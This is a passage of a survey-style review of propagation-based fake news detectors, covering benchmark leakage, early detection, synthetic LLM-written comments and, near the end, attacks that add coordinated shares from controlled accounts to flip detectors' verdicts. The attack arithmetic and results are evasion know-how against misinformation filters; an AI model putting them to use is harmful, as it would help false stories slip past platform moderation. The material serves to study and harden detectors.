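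The User Evidence Network (UEN), introduced in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection* (Karnam, Kundu and colleagues, 2026), replaces personal histories with a graph of who interacts with whom. It links two users if one replied to the other or commented on the other's post. Node2vec then gives each user 128 numbers, which are similar for users who are close in the graph. UEN joins these numbers to the encoding of each post and runs an ordinary GNN over the cascade.

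Karnam and colleagues ordered the stories by date and tested on the latest 20%. On UPFD's Gossipcop graphs, adding the interaction numbers raised accuracy by 3 points, to between 92% and 95% depending on the GNN. They call the version without these numbers text-only, but it uses ready-made BERT encodings because buying the tweets from X cost too much, and the encodings in UPFD's files describe sharers' past tweets. The text-only version is therefore probably close to UPFD, which would explain why it reached 89 to 92% when a separate baseline using the articles' words reached 73%. It would also suggest that the accuracy of UPFD's approach falls several points below its 97.23% when the test stories are newer than the training stories, even with far more training stories.

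The other data set was Fakeddit, with 583,305 posts from the discussion site Reddit. Interaction data improved results there by 6 to 8 points, but Fakeddit labels each post according to the forum in which it appeared. People who regularly talk to one another often use the same forums, so the interaction data may partly reveal the label.

Karnam and colleagues mainly address the problem of cold users, accounts with no record in the training data. They grouped Fakeddit's test posts by the share of participants already in the graph. When more than half were, accuracy was 93%. When none were, it fell to between 63% and 69%, no better than without any user information. UEN builds a profile for a new user from existing ones. It finds similar posts in the training data, then the comments on them most like the new user's, and averages the vectors of the people who wrote those comments. This raised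 accuracy on posts with only new participants to between 72% and 76%.

The same breakdown for Gossipcop shows how well the audience's make-up alone can predict the label. Of the 240 test stories where at most half of the sharers were known, 196 were fake. Always answering "fake" would have scored 82% on these stories, while UEN scored between 85% and 93%. Having many new sharers is a sign of fake news in these data, though this may have more to do with how the stories were collected than with who believes them.

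New users would be less of a problem for UPFD than for UEN's graph, because UPFD requires only that an account has posted before. But an account created for one campaign may have no posts, and a history that predicts fake news on Twitter may not do so elsewhere. *MPPFND* (2025) collected more than 3,500 claims with 440,000 user engagements from three platforms, and found that comment style, engagement and spread differ between them. Its detector, APSL, learns separate structural features for each platform. Using these differences improved detection, but they also mean that a model of sharers trained on one network would need new histories and labels before anyone could trust it on another.

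## Judging a story while its cascade is still small

Bi-GCN and UPFD can judge a story only after people have reacted to it. A cascade usually gives a detector more information as it grows, but by then more people have read the story. Most of the accuracy figures so far come from finished cascades. In the data that Bian and colleagues used, the posts about one story span an average of 2,461 hours (more than three months) on Weibo and 35 to 56 days in the two Twitter sets. A warning that late would come after nearly all of the readers had seen the story.

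Researchers test early detection by cutting old cascades short. Some set a deadline and delete every post after it. Others keep only the first few comments, or a fixed share of the reactions, such as the first 10%.

A deadline matches what a platform would face, but a platform couldn't apply a fixed share, because nobody knows how many reactions make up 10% of an unfinished cascade. Using a fixed share can also leak information from the future. If the fake stories in a collection end up with larger cascades than the real ones, their first tenth is larger too, so a detector that responds to size can use information that no live system would have.

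### Accuracy by the hour

*Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (Monti, Frasca and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GCNFN, reports the most detailed test with deadlines. The team started with claims that Snopes, PolitiFact and BuzzFeed had checked, and trained annotators decided whether each related web page repeated or denied the claim. The resulting dataset had 1,129 article links, about 83% of them true, and 158,951 Twitter cascades from May 2013 to January 2018. Because the team searched for tweets of the article itself, the data also include cascades in which nobody had posted the fact-checkers' verdict, unlike the main sample of Vosoughi and colleagues.

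Each node is a tweet, described by four groups of features:

- **User profile:** location, language, self-description, the account's creation date and whether Twitter had verified it.
- **User activity:** the number of posts, likes and lists.
- **Network and spreading:** who follows whom, follower counts, the retweet tree, the time and device of each retweet, and the source tweet's totals of replies, quotes, likes and retweets.
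- **Content:** the words and hashtags of the tweet.

They guessed each sharer's parent with the same two rules that UPFD later used. They also linked any two users if one followed the other, and gave the network the type of each link. The network applies two graph attention layers, averages over the nodes, and then classifies the story with two ordinary layers.

Monti and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) because always answering "true" would be 83% accurate on these data. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake story a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 50%. The model reached an AUC of 92.7% using all the cascades of a link in its first 24 hours, about 141 on average, and 88.3% using a single cascade.

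They then cut the cascades at every hour from 0 to 24 and trained a separate model for each cut-off. With all of a link's cascades, the AUC passed 90% after about two hours and stopped improving after about 15 hours. With a single cascade, the AUC levelled off after about seven hours, when the cascade had on average 91% of its tweets.

The score jumped between the first tweet and the end of the first hour, which Monti and colleagues see as a sign that propagation matters. This is better evidence than a high early score alone, but there are three problems with it:

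- The first hour adds the profiles of everyone who has shared the story, as well as the links between them. When Monti and colleagues removed feature groups one at a time, user profiles and the network group mattered most, and together they gave an AUC of nearly 90%.
- The model at hour zero has the words of the tweet but not those of the article, so it is a weak stand-in for a text-only detector.
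- The paper does not describe resetting the source tweet's reply and retweet totals at each cut-off. If these are the final totals, the early models received information that did not exist yet.

A more basic limit is that small cascades are harder to classify. In the single-cascade test, accuracy rose with the minimum cascade size and levelled off at six tweets, so Monti and colleagues dropped smaller cascades. That left 5,976 cascades, less than 4% of the total. Even in a cascade of six tweets, a few added accounts can change much of the structure.

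They also tested how well the model performs on newer stories, by training on the oldest 80% of links and testing on the newest 20%. With all of a link's cascades, performance fell slightly once the test stories were more than 180 days newer than the training stories. With single cascades, it fell by only 4% after 260 days. Each test window held an average of about 73 links, perhaps a dozen of them fake, so the result for all of a link's cascades is rough. Splitting by date is still a harder test than splitting at random, though stories about the same event can appear in both the training and test sets.

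Monti and colleagues worked at Fabula AI, which Twitter bought later in 2019. Since then, there seems to have been no public account of Twitter or any other platform using a cascade-based detector to label stories. The evidence that these methods work early therefore comes from experiments on old data.

### Early accuracy from the text

Bian and colleagues also tested Bi-GCN at a series of deadlines after the source post. It reached relatively high accuracy very early and beat RvNN and three classifiers with hand-chosen features at every deadline. They conclude that cascade structure helps early detection.

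But the test doesn't compare Bi-GCN with a text-only detector, and Bi-GCN turns into one when a cascade is small. If nobody has replied to the source post, the tree has a single node, and the classifier's entire input comes from that post's words. In any tree, a quarter of the input does. A good text classifier would therefore be expected to reach high accuracy at the first deadline, whether or not the tree helps. A fair test would compare Bi-GCN with a strong text model at the same deadline.

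*Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It compares propagation-based detectors, given the earliest 10% or 30% of each story's interactions, with models that use only the article. The article-only models include BERT, which uses the text, and BREAK, which uses text and images. The propagation-based detectors include PSGT, a newer model that combines a graph with a transformer.

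| Model | Politifact, 10% | Politifact, 30% | Gossipcop, 10% | Gossipcop, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 66.1% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| UPFD | 86.0% | 88.6% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| PSGT | 86.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| BERT, no cascade | 78.4% | 78.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| BREAK, no cascade | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

At 10%, BREAK beat all three propagation models on both data sets without using any shares. At 30%, the best propagation model was ahead of BREAK by about a point on Politifact and 0.3 points on Gossipcop. The Politifact test set has about 98 stories, so one point there is about one story.

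The cascade helps as it grows, since every propagation model improved between 10% and 30%. UPFD also beat BERT throughout, so the sharers' histories add information beyond the article's text. But a better reading of the article added about as much, and that could be done before anyone had shared the story.

### Filling in the missing part

A detector trained on finished cascades may do badly on small ones simply because they look different. Gong and colleagues list several models that process a cascade as a series of snapshots, so their training includes unfinished cascades. Propagation2Vec, a 2021 model that Saikia and colleagues cite, was designed for partial cascades. It learns from finished cascades how to turn a partial cascade into a vector close to that of the complete one.

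A model can make better use of the early reactions to a story by predicting the rest of the cascade. However, because it predicts from the part it already has, the prediction can't include anything that only later sharers would reveal.

### Reactions written by language models

Since 2024 researchers have also used invented reactions to make up for the lack of real ones. In *Let Silence Speak*, Nan, Sheng and colleagues (2024) address the problem that many users never see a story or choose not to comment. Their method, GenFEND, has a large language model play users with different profiles and write the missing comments.

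Wan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *DELL*, generate a whole reply tree:

1. They draw a synthetic user at random from seven attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, education, family income, political leaning and voter registration.
2. A language model writes a comment on the article as that user.
3. Other synthetic users comment on the article or pick an existing chain of comments and reply to its last entry.
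4. A GNN classifies the resulting tree. Wan and colleagues train several such classifiers, each with a different kind of added analysis, such as the article's emotions or the stance of each comment, and a language model combines their verdicts.

On PHEME, the best version of DELL had an F1 score of 0.820, compared with 0.799 for the best competitor and 0.779 for a text-only model. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the generated comments. When Wan and colleagues gradually removed the comments on a second data set, DELL's performance hardly changed. They interpret this as robustness to missing comments, but it could equally mean that DELL's predictions depend little on them.

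The shape of the generated trees is also poor evidence, because it depends largely on the researcher's settings, which are the same for true and false stories. Wan and colleagues could bring their trees closer to those of Twitter15 and Twitter16 by changing two settings. In PHEME, the best-connected post has links to about 76% of the posts in a real tree and about 40% in a generated one, although they call the two kinds of tree statistically similar.

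Chen, Wei and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier generators in *Structure-aware Propagation Generation with Large Language Models for Fake News Detection*, and they model their synthetic cascades on the structure of real discussions.

#### An experiment with two real comments

In *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured whether and how much generated comments help a detector when a post has only a few real ones. They trained a detector on posts with 16 real comments each and tested it on posts with two. They then tuned a language model on the training comments and had it write 14 more for each test post. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

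| Data set | Test posts | Two real comments | Two real and 14 generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 140 | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| Twitter16 | 77 | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| Weibo16 | 757 | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Weibo20 | 1,274 | 86.6% | 88.6% |

The gain is 2 to 4.5 points. It is larger on the smaller test sets, where four points are only three to six posts, but there is a gain on all four sets and with five other detectors. Comments from DELL's and GenFEND's methods, which Wang and colleagues reran with the same language model, also helped, but by about a point less on average.

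The generated comments must help in some way other than making the test posts look more like the training posts. Accuracy did fall when the total numbers of comments in training and testing differed widely. But when Wang and colleagues removed this mismatch by also cutting the training posts to two comments, accuracy without generated comments was still only 76.8% on Twitter15.

Generated comments probably don't help by showing how people reacted, since they beat the same number of real ones in most settings on Twitter15 and Twitter16. Wang and colleagues credit the knowledge and variety that their generator adds, but that knowledge can be false. In their own example, the generator wrote that the basketball player LeBron James "is still a rookie", which they present as knowledge missing from the original post. James had entered the league in 2003, years before the post.

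#### What a generated reaction can add

Let $x$ be the story, $y$ its label and $g$ the generated reactions. The generator has only $x$, its own fixed weights and some random numbers, which have nothing to do with whether this story is true. So

$$P(y \mid x, g) = P(y \mid x)$$

A classifier that already made perfect use of the story would gain nothing from $g$. Real classifiers fall far short of that, and most of these detectors are much smaller than the language models that write the comments. A generated reply such as "this sounds like an old hoax" can give the detector information that the large model learned in training and the small one did not. Generated reactions are therefore a way to get a language model's assessment of the text, and researchers should compare them with prompting the model for that assessment directly.

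Real replies can contain facts that are not in the story. For example, someone queuing for Prince's supposed secret show in Toronto could report that there was no show, while a synthetic user could only say that the claim seemed doubtful. Generated reactions also cannot show which accounts are sharing the story or what those accounts shared before, which is the evidence UPFD uses.

The equation no longer holds if the generator can retrieve outside information. Gu and colleagues' method, AVOID, simulates a cascade whenever a text classifier is unsure about a story. Most of its agents comment, forward or like according to profiles drawn from real comments. A few "verifier" agents can use fact-checking tools and post a warning that the story might be fake.

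Without any real reactions, AVOID reached 90.8% on Politifact and 89.3% on Gossipcop, 3.4 and 1.5 points above BREAK. Its simulated cascades had nearly the same average depth and structural virality as actual cascades, but this comparison pools fake and real stories, so it doesn't show that the cascades simulated for fake stories resemble the ones fake stories actually attract.

Accuracy fell when Gu and colleagues removed the verifiers, so at least part of the gain comes from agents that check the claim. Looking up a claim is a sensible way to judge a new story, but it is fact-checking, with the verdict passed through an invented cascade. It is also much easier on an old benchmark such as Politifact, where the tools may find the published fact-check behind the label, than on a story that appeared an hour ago, which may not have been fact-checked yet.

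## What accuracy means when test events are new

Even a detector that never searches the web can score well on an old benchmark just by recognising events it saw in training. Researchers usually split the labelled stories at random into training and test data, so if a collection holds many posts about the same event, near-copies of a test story will also be in the training data.

### How one event becomes 80 posts

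Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, trace this problem to how researchers collected Twitter15, Twitter16 and similar datasets. The researchers took events that fact-checkers had covered, searched Twitter for each event's keywords and kept the most influential posts. For Twitter15, according to *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025), they took the keywords from the end of the Snopes web address and edited them by hand until the search returned the right tweets. The keywords are mostly names of people, places or objects, so the posts about one event look very similar, and the researchers gave them all the event's label.

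The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled true, and 78 contain his name. Wu and Hooi set aside 10% of the posts for validation and split the rest three to one, so a random split would put about 54 of the 80 in the training data and 18 in the test data. A detector that reads words can learn that "paul walker" means true. This rule gets the 18 test posts right but would not help it judge a claim that nobody has checked yet. Bi-GCN could easily learn such a rule, since it reads the words of the source post.

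The leak affects much smaller events too. Under the same split, 67.5% of posts go into training, so the probability that a test post from an event with $n$ posts has at least one companion there is

$$1 - 0.325^{\,n-1}$$

When posts are split at random, the chance that a test post has another post from the same event in the training set is 67.5% for an event with two posts and 99.6% for an event with six. In both Twitter collections, events with more than five posts that share keywords make up over 70% of the data. A program that recognised those events, repeated the label it had seen in training and guessed on everything else would be right about 77% of the time without assessing whether any claim was true.

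Some of the posts are exact copies. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, found that a false tweet about the adoption of Steve Jobs appears 12 times word for word in Twitter16 and another five times with small changes. The word "steve" is therefore a strong sign there that a post is false.

Labelling whole events also produces wrong labels. Snopes rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because someone had fabricated the image. The keyword search for that event returned a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photograph, and the tweet went into Twitter15 with the label "false". PHEME should have fewer such errors because journalists labelled its posts one by one. But it covers only nine events, and five of them contain 96% of the posts in the sample Wu and Hooi used.

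### Separating the events

In an event-separated split, no event has posts in both the training set and the test set. Wu and Hooi compared this with the usual random split on eight published models. Four of the models, including Bi-GCN and RvNN, use how a story spreads, and the other four are language models, such as BERT, that use its text. Wu and Hooi balanced the four classes in each data set, so random guessing would score about 25%.

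| Data set | Events | Posts | Best accuracy, events mixed | Best accuracy, events separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 298 | 1,490 | 89.2% | 42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 182 | 818 | 90.2% | 44.3% |
| PHEME (balanced sample) | 9 | 973 | 69.2% | 43.4% |

With events separated, Bi-GCN was the best model on all three data sets, with accuracies of 42.83%, 44.28% and 43.36%. These scores are 18 to 19 points better than guessing but about half of what Bi-GCN scores on random splits of the Twitter data. PHEME's best score fell less because it started lower. Wu and Hooi think it started lower because PHEME's labels belong to posts instead of events, so an event's keywords are less useful for predicting them.

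The same experiment casts doubt on the value of the links in the tree. A much simpler network called MeanText averages the words of the source post and its comments and ignores who replied to whom. It beat all eight models on both Twitter collections, with 48.7% on Twitter15. On PHEME it reached only 32.6%, while a version that read the source post alone reached 42.8%. Wu and Hooi suggest that large models rely more heavily on event keywords and so lose more accuracy when the keywords change. The links might therefore still help a model less prone to memorising events, but Bi-GCN's result provides no evidence of this.

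Stronger language models don't solve the problem either. Pelrine and colleagues trained nine language models on the five largest PHEME events, with three classes. On a random split, RoBERTa reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 87.7%. When they held out the posts about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and trained on the other four events, it scored 29.0%. The best of the nine on this test was the smallest, BERT-Tiny, with 36.5%, while an earlier specialised model had reached 51.3%. Holding out a different event might have changed the ranking, but a fall of almost 60 points is too large to be explained by the choice of event.

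Event-separated scores on PHEME also depend on which events are in the test set, because there are so few. A random split measures how well a detector recognises new posts about claims that fact-checkers have already judged. Platforms need to do this, but they could also do it by matching new posts against a list of checked claims, without predicting whether anything is true. For unchecked claims, the event-separated score is much closer to the accuracy a platform should expect.

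### The mark of the data source

Separating events removes the leak through keywords, but labels can still leak through differences between the tweets' sources. To balance their classes, Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine tweets from several earlier collections with news from verified media accounts. The mix of labels differs by source. In Twitter16, for example, every tweet from the 2016 study by Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues has the label "true". Those tweets attracted shares and replies over an average of 185 hours, while the average for each of the other three sources was at least 567 hours.

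Wu and Hooi tested whether such differences could reveal the label by training a random forest on only two numbers per post, the count of interactions (shares and comments) and the time they spanned. The model used no text, user details or links, and the test events were not in its training data.

| Input, events separated | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 43.0% | 43.3% | 23.2% |
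| Time range of interactions | 37.1% | 44.9% | 27.3% |
| Both | 44.2% | 55.6% | 26.9% |
| Bi-GCN, for comparison | 42.8% | 44.3% | 43.4% |

Using only a cascade's size and duration, the random forest beat Bi-GCN on Twitter15 and was 11 points ahead on Twitter16. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it was barely better than guessing. The test events were new, so the forest couldn't have recognised them, but the training and test posts came from the same sources. A cascade that ended quickly probably came from the 2016 study, and every post from that study is true. Size and duration therefore indicate a post's source, and the source indicates its label.

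Real differences in size and duration between true and false stories would not easily explain 55.6% accuracy with four classes, since a cut-off on cascade size was right only 57% of the time with two classes in the Twitter data of Vosoughi and colleagues. The PHEME comparison is imperfect because its posts drew about 22 interactions each, against about 440 in Twitter16, which left less room for cascades to differ. A more direct check would be to train the same forest to predict each post's source within a single class.

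Wu and Hooi point out that the models they tested do not use these two features, but other detectors use similar information. GCNFN, for example, receives the time of each retweet and the source tweet's total retweets, and GCN weights can pass on a cascade's size even when the readout is an average. Such a detector could learn to tell apart the sources of a merged data set and keep much of its score under an event-separated split. A good event-separated score on Twitter15 or Twitter16 therefore does not by itself show that the way a story spreads reveals whether it is false.

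#### Dates and subjects

The date of a post can reveal its label too. The first digits of a tweet's ID depend on when the user posted it. Pelrine and colleagues trained a random forest on the first three digits alone, using a random split, and it reached a macro F1 of 80.1% on Twitter15. The first two digits were enough to identify non-rumours with an F1 of 99.4%.

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, repeated this test on more data sets, using only true and false posts. Predictions from the date digits scored 85.6% on Twitter15 and 95.9% on Twitter16. An early-2024 version of GPT-4 that read the posts, without training on these data, scored 66.5% and 55.8%. Thibault and colleagues advise against using either collection without explicitly dealing with the problem.

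The leak is smaller in the collections behind UPFD's graphs. Pelrine and colleagues scored 77.3% on Politifact with two digits and 66.2% on Gossipcop with three, where guessing gives about 50%. Leaving out text and tweet dates may not close this leak completely, because some detectors receive the creation date of each sharer's account. People can't share a story before their accounts exist, so the creation date of the newest account in a cascade is the earliest that person could have shared it. Account age could therefore have helped in these experiments partly by dating the story.

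A detector can also separate many of the non-rumours in Twitter15 and Twitter16 from the three rumour classes by subject alone. *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025) found that the non-rumours had a clearly different mix of topics from the rumours and resembled a sample of unlabelled tweets, most of which were about entertainment.

Pelrine and colleagues suggest fixing the mismatch in dates by keeping the false posts, which are harder to find, and replacing the true posts with others from the same period as the false ones. This would not remove the repeated keywords.

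### Judging the publisher

Wu and Hooi's own remedy is Publisher Style Aggregation (PSA), which describes the account that wrote the source post. They compare it to a fact-checker who reads through a user's homepage. It works in four steps:

1. It collects the source posts that the same account wrote in the data available at that point.
2. It turns each post into a table of word vectors and adds up or averages the tables.
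3. It runs filters over the result that respond to patterns of three, four or five words, and keeps the strongest response of each filter.
4. It combines this description of the account's style with a simple encoding of the post in question, from either the source post's words alone or MeanText, and classifies the sum.

PSA doesn't use the propagation tree. When training and test events were kept separate, its best version reached 61.8% accuracy on Twitter15, 64.9% on Twitter16 and 46.3% on PHEME, beating Bi-GCN by 19, 20.6 and 2.9 points.

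It also works early, since most of its evidence exists before anyone reacts. With only the first 10% of comments, it scored 57.5% on Twitter15 and 60.7% on Twitter16. Its score on PHEME stayed at 46.3% because the best version for that dataset does not use comments. It outperformed the propagation models at every cut-off.

PSA depends on accounts being consistent. Wu and Hooi show that most publishers in Twitter15 have posts with only one label, and take this as evidence that a publisher's credibility is stable. This pattern may also result from how the compilers built the collection. If they took true news from media accounts and false rumours from a search on Snopes keywords, an account would tend to have one label whatever its general reliability. The event-separated split doesn't stop the same publisher from appearing in both training and test data.

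The results fit this explanation. PSA gained about 20 points on the two merged collections but only 3 on PHEME, much like the random forest that used size and duration. A test that also separated publishers would show how much of the gain remains and how PSA performs on new accounts, for which it has only the post itself to describe the author's style. Even if the signal is real, a detector that relies on style would probably miss a false story from an outlet with a good record.

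For future data sets, Wu and Hooi recommend taking all samples from the same source and having experts label each post.

### Moving a detector to other data

Training a model on one collection and evaluating it on another is a harder test, because topics, dates and collection methods can all change at once. Wu and Hooi did this with Twitter15 and Twitter16, after removing from the training data any event that also appeared in the test data.

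| Model | Trained on Twitter15, tested on Twitter16 | Trained on Twitter16, tested on Twitter15 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 36.8% | 44.4% |
| MeanText | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| MeanText with PSA | 64.0% | 60.8% |

The two collections have similar sources and the same labels, so this is a mild version of the problem. The shared sources may again explain part of PSA's lead.

Han and colleagues tested their text-free detector on Politifact, which covers politics, and Gossipcop, which covers celebrities. When trained on either dataset, it performed poorly on the other. They attribute this to the very different numbers of nodes and edges in the two datasets' graphs. This is a weakness in the idea that spread is a universal signal, because although reposts take the same form everywhere, the typical size of a cascade depends on the subject and on how the researchers collected the data.

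They then continued training the Politifact model on Gossipcop. It learned the new data but lost much of its accuracy on the old, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the data whenever new stories arrive would avoid this, but would take more and more computation as the data grow. They instead tried two methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without losing earlier ones.

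**Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM)** stores a sample of the old stories. While the model trains on new stories, GEM keeps the loss on that sample from rising above its level at the end of the first stage.

**Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)** adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the old data:

$$L = L_{new} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2$$

$L_{new}$ is the loss on the new stories, $\theta_k$ is one of the network's weights, $\theta_k^*$ is that weight's value after the first stage, and $F_k$ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on that weight. A larger $\lambda$ protects the old knowledge more. The table shows the effect on accuracy when the model learned Politifact first. The last row gives the scores of separate models, each trained and tested on a single collection.

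| Setting | Politifact | Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, λ = 1 | 66.5% | 78.4% |
| EWC, λ = 10,000 | 70.6% | 77.5% |
| EWC, λ = 100,000 | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Separate models | 81.1% | 84.4% |

With the strongest penalty, the combined model scored 7 points below the separate one on Politifact and 9 below on Gossipcop. Han and colleagues found that GEM generally did better than EWC. The Gossipcop scores are less impressive than they look because the original collection has about three real articles for each fake one. If the version Han and colleagues used had the same balance, answering "real" every time would score about 75%.

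Continual learning also requires labels for the new data. Han and colleagues trained on 75% of the second collection. The method would help a platform update a detector after fact-checkers have judged a batch of stories on a new subject, but not on the first day of a new event.

#### No labels from the new subject

Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025), in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, trained detectors on general news, with no labelled stories about COVID-19, and tested them on COVID-19 stories in another language. They trained on English Twitter and tested on Chinese Weibo, and also did the reverse.

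| Model | Tested on Weibo COVID-19 stories | Tested on Twitter COVID-19 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| RoBERTa, text model | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| FNDCD, their method | 75.4% | 69.3% |
| Always answering "fake" | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The last row comes from the test data, where 253 of 399 and 252 of 400 stories are fake. Bi-GCN did worse both times than calling every story fake. Its true accuracy may be even lower, since the F1 scores in the same table are consistent with accuracies of about 52% and 46%.

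FNDCD (Fake News Detection by Causal Debiasing) is a two-layer GCN. It estimates the probability that a training story's label and links follow from its content in a general way rather than depend on a particular event, and it gives stories with a low probability less weight. It beat the constant answer by 12 points in one direction and 6 in the other, so some knowledge seems to carry over to a new subject. Gong and colleagues set the assumed share of unbiased stories at 0.7 for one test and 0.6 for the other, but a platform facing a new subject would have no labels to check that choice.

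### What recent papers test

Many papers on new detectors still report accuracy on random splits of the same collections. *RumorGuard* divides each data set at random into five parts and reports 88.3% on Twitter15 and 88.2% on Twitter16, against 83.7% and 83.2% for Bi-GCN on the same splits. The comparison is fair, but both models could learn event keywords, so the lead of about 5 points could come from better memorising. Yan and colleagues describe no event-separated or time-ordered test for TRGCN, which scored 89.4% and 90.1%. *CausalMamba* (2025) divides Twitter15 into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data, and its description of the set-up does not mention separating events.

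Other papers use harder tests. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) tests its model on three PHEME events left out of training, on Reddit after training on Twitter, on a different data set, and on the latest 300 posts from Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) trains its detector on five PHEME events one after another, from the Ferguson unrest to the Germanwings crash, and divides Twitter16 into five periods. But it counts 1,925 PHEME posts as fake, although the collection has only 638 false rumours. It apparently treats every rumour as fake, so on PHEME its detector learns to recognise rumours, not to judge whether they are true.

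Ordering stories by date is a more realistic test than a random split, but its results can differ greatly from those of event-separated tests. On Gossipcop, Karnam and colleagues reached 92 to 95% on the newest fifth of the stories, about twice the event-separated scores on Twitter15. Part of the reason is that Gossipcop has two classes, while Twitter15 has four, and many of Gossipcop's sharers appear again in later stories. Gossipcop's real articles also all come from a single publisher, both before and after any cut-off date, so a date-ordered test cannot show how much the scores depend on that publisher.

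## How added shares can change a verdict

In the tests so far, on old events and new ones, nobody was trying to mislead the detector. Someone who wants a false story to pass as true can't change the detector, which runs on the platform's computers, or the story's text, if another outlet published it. But anyone with an account can share the story or reply to it, and each share or reply adds a node to the propagation graph.

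The early argument for propagation-based detection was that faking a cascade would take many accounts. That argument's strength depends on how many accounts it takes to change a verdict and whether anyone controls that many.

### How an average shifts

Suppose a detector gives every sharer a suspicion score from 0 to 1, averages the scores, and labels the story fake if the average is above 0.5. A false story has $n$ sharers with an average score of 0.8. An attacker then makes $m$ more accounts share it, each with a score of 0.1. The new average is

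$$\frac{0.8n + 0.1m}{n + m}$$

This drops below 0.5 when $0.4m > 0.3n$, so the verdict changes once $m$ exceeds $0.75n$. The attacker needs more than 15 accounts if the story has 20 sharers, and more than 150 if it has 200. Twitter users shared the post about buses of paid protesters in Austin more than 16,000 times, so an attacker would have needed more than 12,000 accounts to change its verdict.

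The same method can make a true story look false. If the story has 20 sharers averaging 0.2, adding 16 accounts that score 0.9 is again enough. Borderline stories need far fewer added accounts. A false story with 20 sharers averaging 0.55 changes label after three additions at 0.1.

This example is simplified. Real detectors average long lists of numbers and pass the result to a classifier, and many also use attention weights or the story's text. The table shows how attention weights and text would change the count in the example. In the rows that mention text, the text's suspicion score and the sharers' average each make up half of the final score.

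| Detector | Accounts needed | With 20 sharers | With 200 sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | more than 0.75n | 16 | 151 |
| Attention gives added accounts a third of the normal weight | more than 2.25n | 46 | 451 |
| Attention gives added accounts double weight | more than 0.375n | 8 | 76 |
| Text scores 0.3 | more than n/6 | 4 | 34 |
| Text scores 0.8 | more than 6n | 121 | 1,201 |
| Text scores 0.9 | no number is enough | – | – |

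Attention helps against added shares only if the network gives the added accounts less weight than genuine sharers. The network computes these weights from the accounts' features, which the attacker partly controls. In a UPFD model with GAT layers, attention also affects only the graph layers, and the readout still averages all nodes equally, including the added ones.

Using a post's text helps a detector resist added shares when the wording is suspicious, but makes the attack easier when the wording looks true. In Bi-GCN, a quarter of the classifier's input comes from the source post's words, and added replies can change the rest.

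Early verdicts are easier to manipulate because it takes fewer added accounts to change the average of a small cascade. If the accounts in one of Monti and colleagues' six-tweet cascades averaged 0.8, five more would be enough to change the verdict from a plain average. A platform that waits for 200 sharers is harder to fool but gives its verdict later.

### Attacks on user-news graphs

Researchers began attacking graph-based detectors soon after Bi-GCN appeared. *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (2022) describes an attacker who uses accounts they control to post messages and follow other accounts. In the paper's model, each of these actions adds a link to the graph.

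In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested detectors that use a user-news graph. Their attacker can add shares but can't delete any, because a platform may keep a record of deleted shares. The attacker sees the whole graph, including the labels, and knows which type of GNN the detector uses but not its trained weights. The attacker doesn't change the detector's training data.

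On Politifact the attacker had 170 accounts, each with its own limit of between one and five new shares. Together they could add at most 350 shares to a graph that had about 1.07 million.

In the main experiments, the controlled accounts added shares only to stories other than the target. Message passing carried the effect to the target through accounts linked to both the target and those stories. A new share changes an account's values, which changes the evidence the account provides about every other story it has shared.

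Wang and colleagues measure the attack success rate, which is the fraction of targeted stories that the detector gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before it. The table gives the rates for fake stories, next to the rates after adding shares at random.

| Detector | Politifact, random shares | Politifact, attack | Gossipcop, random shares | Gossipcop, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
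| GCN | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| GAT | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Before the attack, the three detectors correctly classified 80 to 87% of the Politifact stories. Mistakes they were already making could explain a good part of the 0.28 and 0.33, but little of the 0.92. The Politifact figures are also rough because the team targeted only 62 stories there.

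Wang and colleagues attribute the GCN's weakness to the low breakdown point of its weighted average. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad values that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For an ordinary average it is practically zero, since one extreme value can move the average any distance. The suspicion scores in the example can't do that because they stay between 0 and 1, but the values inside a neural network have no such limit.

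GraphSAGE's separate record of a story's own values and GAT's unequal weights give both some protection that a GCN lacks.

Two of their other results match the arithmetic. Stories that the detector was unsure about were easier to attack: against the GAT detector on Politifact, the success rate was 0.33 for fake stories with a score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.18 for the others. Popular stories were harder to attack. With only ten controlled accounts on Politifact, the success rates were:

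| Sharers of the story | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
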